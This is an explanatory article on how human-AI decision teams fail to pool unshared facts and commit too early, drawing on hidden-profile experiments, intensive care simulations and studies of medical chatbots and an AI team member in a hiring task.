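# Information sharing and premature commitment in human-AI decision teams

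## What a human-AI decision team is and how it can fail

A human-AI decision team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that contribute to a single decision, such as which disease a patient has or which applicant to hire. Research on these teams draws on decades of work by psychologists on how groups of people share information, and by engineers on how pilots and plant operators use automated equipment. Two failures recur in this research: a fact that only one member has never reaches the others, or the team settles on an answer when gathering more evidence would still be worth the time and effort. The second is called premature commitment, or premature closure in medicine.

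Definitions of a human-AI team differ on how many people it must include. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, count one person and one AI system as a team if they work interdependently toward shared objectives. This includes the very common case of a doctor or patient alone with a chatbot. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, require at least two people, which keeps attention on the interactions between people, where much of the trouble starts.

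### An intensive care case

Bienefeld and colleagues watched 45 four-person teams of intensive care physicians and nurses treat a simulated patient at a Swiss teaching hospital. Each team also had an AI system, a ventilator that continuously reads the patient's breathing data and adjusts its own settings. In one of the three scenarios, the patient has several injuries and a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space between a lung and the chest wall. The lung collapses, and if pressure in that space keeps rising, the heart can no longer fill properly.

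One exchange that the researchers quote evidently comes from this scenario. Somebody had proposed pericardial tamponade, a build-up of fluid in the sac around the heart. A colleague disagreed because the breathing readings on the ventilator were far too low and "I cannot get a clear sound on the right lung". Tamponade and air trapped around a lung can both follow a chest injury and make blood pressure collapse, but tamponade alone does not silence one lung. The treatments also differ, since trapped air is let out with a needle between the ribs, while tamponade is treated with a drain into the sac around the heart.

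In a hypothetical team that the study does not describe, the colleague with the stethoscope might keep quiet. Only that person would know about the silent lung, and the low readings would be on a screen that nobody else was looking at. Everyone else would see falling blood pressure in an injured patient, which is reasonably consistent with a tamponade. The team could fail this way even after a long, polite discussion. It could also fail after every fact had been shared, if someone mentioned the lung only after the team had made up its mind and nobody reconsidered the diagnosis.

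Failing to share information and committing too early each make the other more likely. Once the team has settled on tamponade, its questions narrow to the heart, and nobody asks who has listened to the lungs. Anyone with a finding that does not fit must now contradict a plan instead of adding to a list. Bienefeld and colleagues name embarrassment, doubt about one's own knowledge and fear of conflict as the usual deterrents to speaking up. While the finding goes unmentioned, the diagnosis looks better supported than it is because everything anyone has said fits it, so the team sees no reason to keep looking. Extra time will not help unless someone uses it to ask about the lungs.

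A quick decision is not always premature. *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the textbook sequence: gather and share information, put it together, generate and compare possible diagnoses, decide, and then re-evaluate. Under time pressure, clinicians rely more on pattern recognition, which skips most of these steps and is often right because most patients have common diseases. A patient with a tension pneumothorax may have only minutes to live without treatment. The imagined team's commitment is premature because listening to the chest first would take only a few seconds and could change the treatment.

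Real intensive care teams have more points where a fact can fail to be passed on. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) observed six critical care teams on their morning rounds, which usually included four to ten people, among them a senior physician, trainees, a pharmacist, respiratory therapists and bedside nurses.

### Three roles for the AI

An AI system can enter such a team as an adviser, as a member with facts of its own, or as a facilitator.

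An adviser recommends an answer. In the intensive care case, it might list pneumothorax when everybody was thinking about the heart, and so lead the team to reconsider a conclusion it had reached too early. But a confident answer that arrives early can also lead the team to stop considering alternatives. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes both effects in its title. Forty-six physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with an AI adviser, and the invitation did not disclose that some of its answers were wrong. Following a system's output instead of checking the evidence is called automation bias. Clinicians can also trust AI too little, and may then spend so long reviewing its output that they gain nothing, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

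An AI adviser helps much less with pooling facts, because it works with what people give it. If nobody enters the finding about the right lung, the recommendation will leave it out, just as the team's own reasoning does, and the team may take the agreement between the two as confirmation.

The ventilator is the second kind of participant, one that holds information the others may lack. Its readings count as unshared information until someone opens the right screen. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, warn that such data "may never surface if humans do not know to ask for it". An AI in this role can therefore cause the failure to pool facts, because it is one more place where a fact can go unnoticed. It may also reduce that failure, because it can collect data that no person has and because, according to Bienefeld and colleagues, a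 nurse may find it easier to contradict a senior physician by pointing at a reading than by offering an opinion.

A facilitator steers how the group discusses without supplying facts or choosing the answer. It might ask what each member has examined and found before the team acts. Gonzalez and colleagues describe language models that can prompt a team to clarify its priorities, summarize a debate or bring hidden assumptions into the open. *AI-Augmented Co-Design in Healthcare* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler assistant, tried with six four-person design teams, that nudged them on timing, turn-taking and handing over work. The first aim of facilitation is to bring out facts that nobody has mentioned, and it may also slow down an early agreement. But a summary halfway through that repeats what most members have said could make the majority view look more settled than it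 is, and a prompt about the time might hurry the group into a decision.

These roles describe what a system does at a given moment, and a single chatbot can take all of them within one conversation. If a team asks for a neutral summary and the chatbot adds a recommended diagnosis, the chatbot is acting as an adviser, even if the team thinks it is only summarizing.

### What a language model sees

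Most of the recent experiments use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further by rewarding useful replies. When someone uses it, the model works from that training and from whatever text, images or data the user or connected software supplies. In a medical case, it does not examine the patient, so its only information about the patient may be two lines typed by a relative. If a hospital connects it to the patient's records and monitors, it receives that data directly and can contribute facts the other team members don't have.

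*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what kind of care was needed and which conditions might be involved. Some participants could consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

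The transcripts show that users and models failed to pool information in both directions. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, so part of the loss happened when users described the symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that left out part of what the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The rest of the loss happened when the model named a relevant condition but the user left it out of the final answer.

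The data come from 2024 and the models are old. Newer models know more medicine, but that alone does not make them ask for what the user has left out. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted cases that open with a vague complaint. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient wrote that they were throwing up, maybe from food poisoning. All three models offered home care, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. The patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, so the vomiting could have been an emergency.

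Here the model commits too early, and its answer can keep the decisive fact from coming out, because a patient who has read about bland foods may close the chat before mentioning it. Instructing the models to ask questions first reduced the number of runs in which they gave advice before asking from 9 to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. With only four cases and one run for each model and condition, the test shows that models can commit too early but can't establish how often they do.

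### Patients who bring an AI

*Reimagining Healthcare Teams* (James, Singh and colleagues, 2023), an issue brief for AHRQ, proposes that the diagnostic team now has three kinds of member: patient, clinician and AI. The AI receives data from the patient and the clinician and returns its output to both, while the patient and clinician continue to talk to each other. The clinician must make sure the roles are clear. The brief does not test this framework.

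Its example is a 72-year-old woman who comes for her yearly checkup after her smartwatch has alerted her three times in a month to an abnormal heart rhythm. She did not call the office, because she felt fine and does not trust the watch. Her older sister has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can come and go. The patient's own heart tracing at the visit is normal, and a clinician who saw only the tracing could reasonably stop there. The case for more testing depends on what the watch recorded and what the patient knows about her sister.

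Chatbots have since made this triad common. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organization KFF, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice within the past year (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). Some people who use it this way want a diagnosis, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). In an August 2026 survey in China, 69.7% of 1,333 respondents said that they take the AI's advice to their doctor (经济观察报, 2026, *先问AI再看医生*, "Ask AI first, then see the doctor"). The share is probably lower among patients in general, since 92% of the respondents had already used AI for medical questions. But the same article mentions a Fudan University study in which about seven in ten of 75 doctors had seen patients who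 brought AI advice to their clinics.

A patient like this may bring a clinician a conclusion without the facts behind it. Hua and colleagues ran 12 conversations without special instructions, and none contained a structured summary that the patient could read to a clinician. With special instructions, 10 of 12 conversations contained one.

### How researchers judge these teams

The obvious measure of a team is whether its final answer is right. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends scoring the physician and the AI together on accuracy, time to decision and the physician's confidence, and comparing the results with those of physicians working alone. Testing the AI against physicians would not show whether physicians do better with its help. Outcome measures are necessary, but they don't distinguish careful teams from lucky ones. A team that correctly guesses pneumothorax without checking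 anything scores the same for accuracy as a team that listened to both lungs, but it is more likely to misdiagnose the next patient.

Researchers also measure the process: which facts members mention, how many options they consider, and whether and when they change their minds. Bienefeld and colleagues measured both performance and process. Two senior physicians scored each video against a checklist of 29 to 34 items on diagnosis and treatment. A trained observer who did not know the hypotheses labeled 9,850 events in the teams' behavior. The better half of the teams voiced doubts 5.7 times per 20 minutes and the weaker half 4.7 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The order of events did differ. In the better teams, members voiced doubts immediately after checking the ventilator's data far more often than chance would predict (z = 5.09, where anything above 1.96 counts as significant),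 while the weaker teams showed no significant pattern (z = 0.87). The study is observational, so this does not show that consulting the ventilator made teams better. Stronger clinicians may understand what they read there and speak up because of it.

Process measures can also detect changes that an accuracy score would miss. Wolf and colleagues put 14 pairs of an anesthesiologist and a nurse through a simulated operating room crisis, half of them with a computerized decision aid, and analyzed video of their conversations. The aid made the pairs' ways of deciding more alike and gave the nurses a stronger role in them, but it also caused friction between step-by-step analysis and quick recognition. But Shaikh and Eppich note that the standard checklists for clinical teamwork were designed for all-human teams and do not record whether anyone drew information out of the AI or overrode it for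 a good reason.

Most of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing the right answer. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tracks how physicians revise their diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestion, but a revision is a correction only if the new diagnosis is true. Judging whether an unmentioned fact mattered also requires knowing the right answer. Agreement within the team is not a substitute, because team members also agree when they have committed too early.

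Researchers therefore design tasks with a known correct answer. For the UK study, three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others, who had not seen that answer, listed the relevant conditions. Laboratory studies can also control who holds which fact. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), each group member receives four public and four private clues per puzzle, so that no member can solve it alone. Psychologists call such tasks hidden profiles. They are somewhat less realistic than real decisions. In a hiring experiment, the researchers invent the candidates and decide beforehand which of them is best, whereas a real employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

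## Why groups miss facts that only one member holds

A hidden profile is a distribution of facts in which each member's own facts favor a wrong option and only the pooled facts show the right one. Information is called shared if every member had it before the discussion began, and unshared if only one member did. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, point out that a hidden profile can arise only if the unshared facts favor the better option and the shared facts favor a different one.

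Suppose three clinicians must choose between diagnosis A and diagnosis B. All three know the same three findings that support B. Each also knows two findings supporting A that the other two don't know. Assume every finding is equally strong.

| | Findings for A | Findings for B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 knows | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 |
| Clinician 2 knows | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 |
| Clinician 3 knows | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3 |
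| The team knows | six | three |

Each clinician sees the same three findings for B and two findings for A that the others don't have, so all of them would vote for B, which is wrong. Adding up their private tallies also favors B, by nine to six, because it counts each finding for B three times. Only a list of the separate findings shows that A leads by six to three. The team doesn't need the whole list, though. Hearing one of the colleagues' findings for A gives a clinician a tie, and hearing a second puts A ahead.

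In a manifest profile, the opposite of a hidden profile, each member's facts already favor the best option. A quick vote then gives the right answer, so a long discussion can't improve the decision, though it can teach the members something. Hidden profiles interest psychologists because discussion in these cases could lead a group to a better decision than any member would make alone.

### The student election experiment

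Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether talking has this effect. Psychology students at Miami University read about three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Other students had rated the candidates' traits and policies beforehand. By those ratings, Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, and B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

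In 18 groups, every member read all the material. In the rest, each member read only part of it, although the four descriptions together contained all of it. In one version, every description favored B. Each gave two of A's eight good points and all four of his bad ones, but all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. In another version, two members' descriptions favored B and the other two favored C. The instructions warned all participants that the others in their group might have information they lacked.

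| What members read | Members favoring A before discussion | Members favoring A after | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Part, leaning toward B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Part, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Overall, 18% of the 38 partly informed groups chose A, compared with 83% of the fully informed ones. In the version that leaned toward B, discussion strengthened the members' mistaken first impressions, raising individual support for B from 61% before the meeting to 75% after it. All seven partly informed groups that chose A included at least two members who had favored him from the start. Only one of the experiment's 56 groups chose a candidate whom none of its members had initially preferred.

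Stasser and Titus also asked participants to write down what they remembered before and after the meeting. Afterwards, members of the partly informed groups recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which everyone had already read. They did not recall significantly more of his bad points, which they should have learned from one another if they had pooled their facts. Splitting the members between B and C also brought no improvement, though the researchers had predicted it would. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) later found that disagreement does help.

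The result held up in a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The size of the effect depends on whether that ratio compares probabilities or odds. If fully informed groups succeed 83% of the time, as in the student election, about 10% of hidden-profile groups would reach the right answer under the first reading and about 38% under the second. Brodbeck and colleagues put the usual success rate of hidden-profile groups between 0% and 30%, in tasks that include medical diagnosis and criminal investigation and with experienced practitioners as well as students.

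### More people can mention a shared fact

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Stasser and Titus reasoned that group members rarely mention everything they know, and that a fact is more likely to come up if more members could mention it. Suppose that each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. If n members know it, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody mentions it is

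1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member independently has a probability p = 0.3 of mentioning a fact they hold, a fact that three members share comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one member holds comes up 30% of the time. This difference arises even if nobody is careless or stubborn, because three people can mention the shared fact and only one can mention the other.

The three clinicians in the example would together mention, on average, two of the three findings for B and 1.8 of the six findings for A. An outsider listening in would think the case was evenly balanced. Any one clinician would have only about a 35% chance of hearing the two extra findings needed to tip the count toward A.

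Adding people makes this imbalance worse. In a team of six, a fact that everyone knows comes up 88% of the time, while an unshared fact still comes up only 30% of the time. This agrees with Lu, Yuan and McLeod's finding that larger groups typically talk longer and cover a greater proportion of their shared information. They do not necessarily cover more of what only one member knows.

Extra time should help unshared facts come out, because a group eventually mentions all the shared ones. Under the same assumptions, a second round among the three clinicians would add an average of 0.7 new findings for B and 1.3 for A. Brodbeck and colleagues report that Larson and colleagues developed this extension of the theory in 1994 and later found support for it in medical teams. So a team that stops early loses mostly unshared facts. However, groups can waste the extra time on repetition, since they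 also return to shared facts more often than to unshared ones once someone has raised them.

The formula is only a rough model because p varies from fact to fact. Stasser and Titus expected members to more easily recall facts that support their current preference, and to feel that they ought to argue for it. Clinicians who lean toward B would then mention their findings for A less than 30% of the time. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted group discussion, lists other reasons members stay silent, including leaving the work to others and nervousness about speaking.

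In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount they discussed unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions.

### Groups negotiate over their first preferences

A group may also hardly discuss the facts. Its members can instead say which option they prefer and adopt the majority's choice, which Brodbeck and colleagues call a negotiation focus. In the clinicians' case, this ends the meeting almost at once because all three prefer B.

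How common this is depends on the setting. Brodbeck and colleagues cite a study of juries by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington in which about a third voted early and often, another third reviewed the evidence before turning to a verdict, and the rest had no clear style. They also describe an experiment by Gigone and Hastie in which groups made 36 similar decisions, spending an average of about a minute and a half on each. Those groups combined their opinions and "paid little attention to anything else". A committee with a long agenda probably behaves more like these groups than like a jury.

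Groups also negotiate more when the task is presented as a matter of judgment rather than as a problem with a solution, and they may negotiate more when members don't know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a criminal case to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when some crucial clues were unshared. The researchers attributed the difference to strangers aggregating their views while acquaintances pooled their information.

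### Facts gain credit when someone can confirm them

An unshared fact is still at a disadvantage once someone mentions it. When a clinician mentions a finding for B, two colleagues can say they saw it too, but nobody can do that for a finding only one clinician has. Psychologists call the extra credit a fact gains from such confirmation social validation. People also tend to trust information they already had over information they hear from others, which favors shared facts because every member already had them. Brodbeck and colleagues report that Mojzisch and colleagues separated these two effects and found that confirmation raised people's opinion of a fact whether or not they had known it beforehand.

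Confirmation by colleagues matters less when everyone can check the fact themselves, for example on a chart. This may partly explain why, in the intensive care study by Bienefeld and colleagues, a nurse could find it easier to contradict a senior physician by pointing at a ventilator reading.

Giving a confirmed fact more credit is sometimes reasonable. In a laboratory task every fact is true, so participants are always wrong to discount a lone report. On a hospital ward, however, the one person who heard no breath sounds may have placed the stethoscope badly, and a second listener adds evidence. Even then, checking an unconfirmed finding is better than merely giving it less weight, which loses the information.

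Giving a fact more weight merely because it is repeated is harder to defend. Hearing about b1 from three colleagues who all read it in the same record provides no more evidence than hearing about it once. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of groups' failure to people not correcting for such repetition.

### People read new facts in light of their first choice

All the explanations so far depend on interaction between group members. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested whether the failure would occur without it. Participants read partial information about several job candidates. Then, instead of joining a discussion, each read the record of an invented one in which the speakers exchanged every available fact but reached no decision. Nobody could withhold facts or press for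 agreement. Even so, most participants whose own information had been misleading failed to pick the best candidate.

The participants also rated the facts they had read, and judged those that supported their initial choice to be better information than those that contradicted it. This difference statistically explained why they stuck with that choice. Such a bias can arise without any wish to be right. People have a reason to look closely at a new fact when it contradicts what they believe, and looking closely tends to turn up weaknesses. They don't examine facts that fit their beliefs as closely, so they miss the weaknesses in them.

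Social validation could have produced some of the effect in this experiment, because whenever a speaker in the invented discussion mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, separated the effect of social validation from that of individual first impressions. They asked 90 students to choose among three applicants for a professorship. Some students began with facts favoring applicant C, while their two fictitious colleagues had facts favoring B, and the full set favored A. Students swayed by their colleagues' confirmation should have moved to B, while those who kept their first impression should have stayed with C. A second experiment also removed the conversational format. Faulmüller and colleagues concluded that the bias can occur without any influence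 from the group. Comparing their results with those of real groups, they estimated that almost half of all groups would still miss the right answer after exchanging every relevant fact.

By that estimate, slightly more than half of groups that fully pooled their information would succeed, compared with at most 30% or so of ordinary groups. Better pooling is therefore well worth the effort, but a large share of the failures would remain.

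Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, found a similar loss in an online task. They had 29 teams of five pool clues about an art theft by text chat. For each question, every player had one clue that the whole team shared and one private clue. After five minutes, 66.2% of players picked the right culprit from five suspects. The researchers then gave a statistical model the same clues and messages that each player had seen, and it picked the right culprit up to 77.2% of the time, so players had received useful information that they did not use. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than those figures imply, because the researchers chose the model's settings to maximize its score on the same data.

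### How the causes combine

Brodbeck and colleagues join these explanations in what they call the information asymmetries model. An asymmetry here is any imbalance in how a group holds or handles its facts. The hidden profile itself is an asymmetry in distribution, and it exists before anyone speaks. Three more can arise during the discussion:

- a negotiation focus, in which members trade opinions in place of facts;
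- a discussion bias, in which they mention and repeat shared facts and facts that support their preferences;
- an evaluation bias, in which they give those same facts more credit.

The model's main prediction is that a group will outperform its individual members, or a simple vote, only when the facts form a hidden profile and the group handles them without these biases. In a manifest profile, the biases keep members from learning new information but are unlikely to lead to a wrong decision, because the preferences they reinforce are correct.

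The biases should also make each other worse. Negotiation ends the discussion early, while shared facts dominate it most. Members who think little of a fact that contradicts their preference are less likely to bring it up, so evaluation bias worsens discussion bias. In the clinicians' example, someone who doubts the importance of a5 may never mention it, which leaves the others with one less reason to question B. Brodbeck and colleagues cite evidence for some of these links but say researchers had not yet tested others, such as whether negotiating makes members' evaluations more biased.

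If the causes do reinforce each other, a remedy for only one of them should often work poorly. Brodbeck and colleagues believe past studies fit this pattern, because methods that failed or gave mixed results had changed only one or a few of the asymmetries, while successful ones had changed several. Since they drew the pattern from studies that were already published, it supports the model less strongly than a new test would.

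Several of the remedies they recommend take little effort. Members can keep their preferences to themselves until everyone feels that the group has discussed all the information. The group can treat gathering facts and deciding as separate tasks, or rank every option so that none drops out unnoticed. A leader can ask factual questions and deliberately repeat what only one person has said. Experienced leaders of medical teams do this more as a discussion goes on, and their teams' decisions tend to be better, although good leaders may improve decisions in other ways too. A leader who pushes for an answer is a risk, because in a hidden profile the leader, like everybody else, probably prefers the wrong option.

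Knowing who is likely to know what, which psychologists call transactive memory, also helps. A clinician who knows that a colleague has taken the patient's drug history can ask for it, and has a reason to believe the answer even if nobody else can confirm it. Groups with this knowledge discuss more unshared facts and solve hidden profiles more often. A general warning that others may have different information seems to help much less. Stasser and Titus gave one to all their participants, and the groups still tended to miss unshared facts.

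### Whether real teams face hidden profiles

In these experiments, the right option is the one with the most support. Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean only the option that most of the group's information favored, and they noted that a more complete set of facts might favor another. Even when every member had read all the information, three of their 18 groups did not choose Candidate A. Real facts also differ in strength. In the chest injury case, one silent lung could outweigh several signs that point toward the heart, so a team that pooled all its findings and then counted them could still treat the wrong condition.

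A more serious doubt is whether hidden profiles are common enough outside the laboratory to matter. Brodbeck and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how common hidden profiles were, and that researchers had no way to recognize one in a working team. They thought it much more plausible that manifest profiles were the usual case, because a hidden profile requires every member to hold an atypical sample of the facts.

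The split of findings among the clinicians in the example is untypical. Six of the nine findings support A and three support B. If each clinician learned five of the nine at random, a given clinician would see more support for B than for A only 12% of the time. All three would do so about once in 600 cases, and at least two, enough to carry a vote, about 4% of the time.

But facts are not spread at random in real teams. Everyone on a medical team reads the same referral letter and looks at the same monitor, while a detail from a relative or a physical examination may reach only one person. If the shared facts suggest a common disease and the unshared details suggest a rare one, the whole team can favor the same wrong diagnosis far more often than if the facts were spread at random. This seems quite likely in medicine, where different diseases can begin with the same obvious symptoms. However,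 this argument is based on how such teams work, not on measurements of how often they face a hidden profile.

Other differences between laboratories and workplaces could make sharing information either easier or harder at work. Coworkers usually know each other, which helped in the experiment by Gruenfeld and colleagues. But they may also have reasons to keep quiet that participants in an experiment lack, such as protecting their influence or pushing through a choice that benefits them. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, question the usual assumption that group members cooperate. Experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. Brodbeck and colleagues found no sign that professionals in medical diagnosis or auditing learn to pool information simply by making many group decisions.

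How much trouble a team should take to guard against hidden profiles depends less on how often they occur than on that frequency multiplied by the harm of missing one. Brodbeck and colleagues recommend simple precautions whenever a group's decision draws on knowledge spread among its members, and more demanding ones, such as choosing members who disagree, when a good decision is essential. They knew of no published evidence that such precautions make decisions worse when the profile is manifest, but they wanted more research on the question. Asking three clinicians what each has found that the others may not know takes perhaps a minute, so it could be worthwhile even if it rarely changes the diagnosis.

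## What happens when the AI holds some of the facts

Suppose a chatbot replaces the third clinician in the earlier example and has read only that clinician's notes. Only the chatbot has findings a5 and a6, but it recommends diagnosis B because its facts, like everyone else's, favor B. A chatbot that had read all three clinicians' notes would recommend A. Someone in the room would also know each of its facts, but the chatbot would have pooled them before anyone spoke.

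Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested both situations against teams that had no AI.

### The pilot-selection experiment

In teams, 215 students played an airline's selection committee and chose a pilot from four candidates called Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta. There were 81 teams. The researchers wrote ten attributes for each candidate. Gamma had seven good and three bad attributes, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided the 40 attributes into three overlapping shares. Every share contained all of Gamma's bad attributes and all the good attributes of the other three candidates. Most of Gamma's good attributes and all of the others' bad attributes appeared in only one share each.

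The table shows how the candidates look to someone who combines one, two or three of these shares.

| Attributes combined | Gamma | Each other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One share | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| Any two shares | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| All three shares | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Someone with a single share should prefer anyone but Gamma, while two complete shares are already enough to put Gamma ahead.

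Participants had ten minutes to memorize their share of the information. They then named their preferred candidate and talked face to face for up to 30 minutes. Each participant would receive a €3 bonus if the team chose correctly. Some teams also had a laptop running Alex, a chatbot built on an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team and said it had relevant information, but didn't say how much.

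Twenty-five teams had three people and no AI. Another 28 teams had three people and an AI, Alex, that was given all 40 attributes. The last 28 teams had two people and an Alex that was given only the third share of the attributes.

| | No AI | Alex with all the facts | Alex with one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams choosing Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
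| Teams whose choice matched Alex's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in Alex, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Random guessing would have picked Gamma 25% of the time. The fully informed Alex was associated with a large improvement, while teams with the partly informed Alex did about as well as they would have without it. But with so few teams, the true effect of the partly informed Alex could be anywhere from roughly 24 points worse to 24 points better.

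### Pooling the facts or following the advice

The fully informed Alex recommended Gamma, the right choice, so the 19 teams that accepted its advice are the same 19 that chose correctly. Some of them may have compared the candidates properly, and others may have just copied the answer.

The jump in unshared facts mentioned, from 39% to 79%, doesn't necessarily mean that people became more willing to share what they knew, either. Zercher and colleagues noticed on the videos that once the team had started using Alex, the person at the laptop mentioned significantly more than the others, because that person was reading Alex's answers aloud, which did get the facts to everyone.

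One result suggests that the facts Alex shared influenced teams, and not only its recommendation. Alex gave its complete list of attributes to 22 of the 28 teams, and 18 of those chose Gamma. Only one of the six teams that never got the complete list chose Gamma. But those six teams may have used Alex less in general, and perhaps some never got a clear recommendation either.

The success rate is also compatible with both explanations. Faulmüller and colleagues estimated that slightly more than half of groups would find the right answer after exchanging every relevant fact. Of the 28 teams with the fully informed Alex, 68% found it, but with so few teams the difference could be due to chance. I think the list and the advice both helped, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require one version of Alex that lists every fact without recommending anyone,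 and another that recommends Gamma without giving a list.

Alex was probably more useful in this study than a similar chatbot would be at work, because participants had to rely on memory. Before the discussion, they could recall only about ten of the 24 attributes they had just tried to memorize. Much of what the all-human teams failed to mention may therefore have been forgotten rather than withheld. Alex partly substituted for written notes, which clinicians and hiring committees usually have and can reread.

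Alex also had the scoring rule that the researchers used to define the best candidate. Its hidden instructions were to weight every attribute equally and compare the number of good and bad ones. The teams evidently didn't assume this rule, since they most often asked Alex how much particular attributes should count. In a real hiring decision, nobody has a rule that is correct by definition.

### True facts and a wrong recommendation

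The partly informed Alex recommended Alpha, Beta or Delta because its share of the facts favored them. Those facts were true, and a participant who combined Alex's list with their own complete share would have seen Gamma ahead, with five good points and three bad ones, against four of each for each of the others. Alex also gave its full list to 22 of these 28 teams, but only five of the 22 chose Gamma.

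Zercher and colleagues explain this by social validation. Nobody in the team could confirm the facts that only Alex had, so people trusted Alex less, doubted its output and relied on their earlier opinions. These teams did question Alex's answers more than twice as often as teams with the fully informed version. In the videos, they also seemed more surprised by new facts from Alex than from a person.

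But distrust of the AI may not explain the failure. The teams with Alex succeeded about as often as the all-human teams, in which a third person held the same share of the facts. People may have used Alex's facts as badly as groups normally use a colleague's. The difference in trust was also small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured it after the discussion. So the low trust could be a result of Alex's bad advice instead of a reason for ignoring its facts.

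The teams discussed the unshared facts that Alex held more than the ones the two people held. They seem to have gone wrong afterwards, when they weighed the facts against their first preferences. All eight teams that got the right answer included someone who had preferred Gamma before the discussion, and so did six of the seven successful all-human teams. With the fully informed Alex, success didn't depend on having such a member.

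There is also little sign that the partly informed Alex got people to share more of what they knew. Alex held eight of the 24 unshared facts, and the teams mentioned about 14 in total. If those included all eight of Alex's, the two people contributed about six of their own 16, or 36%, which is close to the 39% in the all-human teams. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since some teams never got Alex's full list. But most of the increase in unshared facts mentioned came from Alex adding its own.

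A team therefore needs to decide separately how far to trust an AI's facts and how far to trust its recommendation, because the recommendation also depends on the facts the AI lacks. In a hidden profile, every member, human or chatbot, can be completely reliable about the facts and still be wrong about the answer. The sensible response to the partly informed Alex was to keep its facts but reject its advice. Thirteen of the 22 teams with usable data did reject the advice, but at least five of them then chose a different wrong candidate.

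The trust questionnaire couldn't capture this distinction because it averaged items such as whether Alex "had good knowledge of the candidates" and whether it was "like a real expert in assessing the candidates". Someone who understood the situation perfectly would have agreed with the first and disagreed with the second.

Facts and recommendations also call for different checks. A team can compare a reported lab value with the patient's record. To check a recommendation, the team has to ask what the AI based it on and what information the AI lacked. As a precaution, a team could ask a chatbot for facts before asking for a recommendation, and then treat the recommendation as one more prediscussion preference. This follows from Brodbeck and colleagues' advice that members withhold their preferences until the group has discussed the information, although nobody in this experiment tried it with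 an AI. Outside the laboratory, the facts need checking too, because language models sometimes make them up.

### Knowing what the AI knows

Teams could have used the partly informed Alex much better if they had known how much of the information it had. Their not knowing this was a gap in the team's transactive memory, its knowledge of who knows what. When that memory works, each person learns and remembers things in their own area, and the others only need to remember whom to ask.

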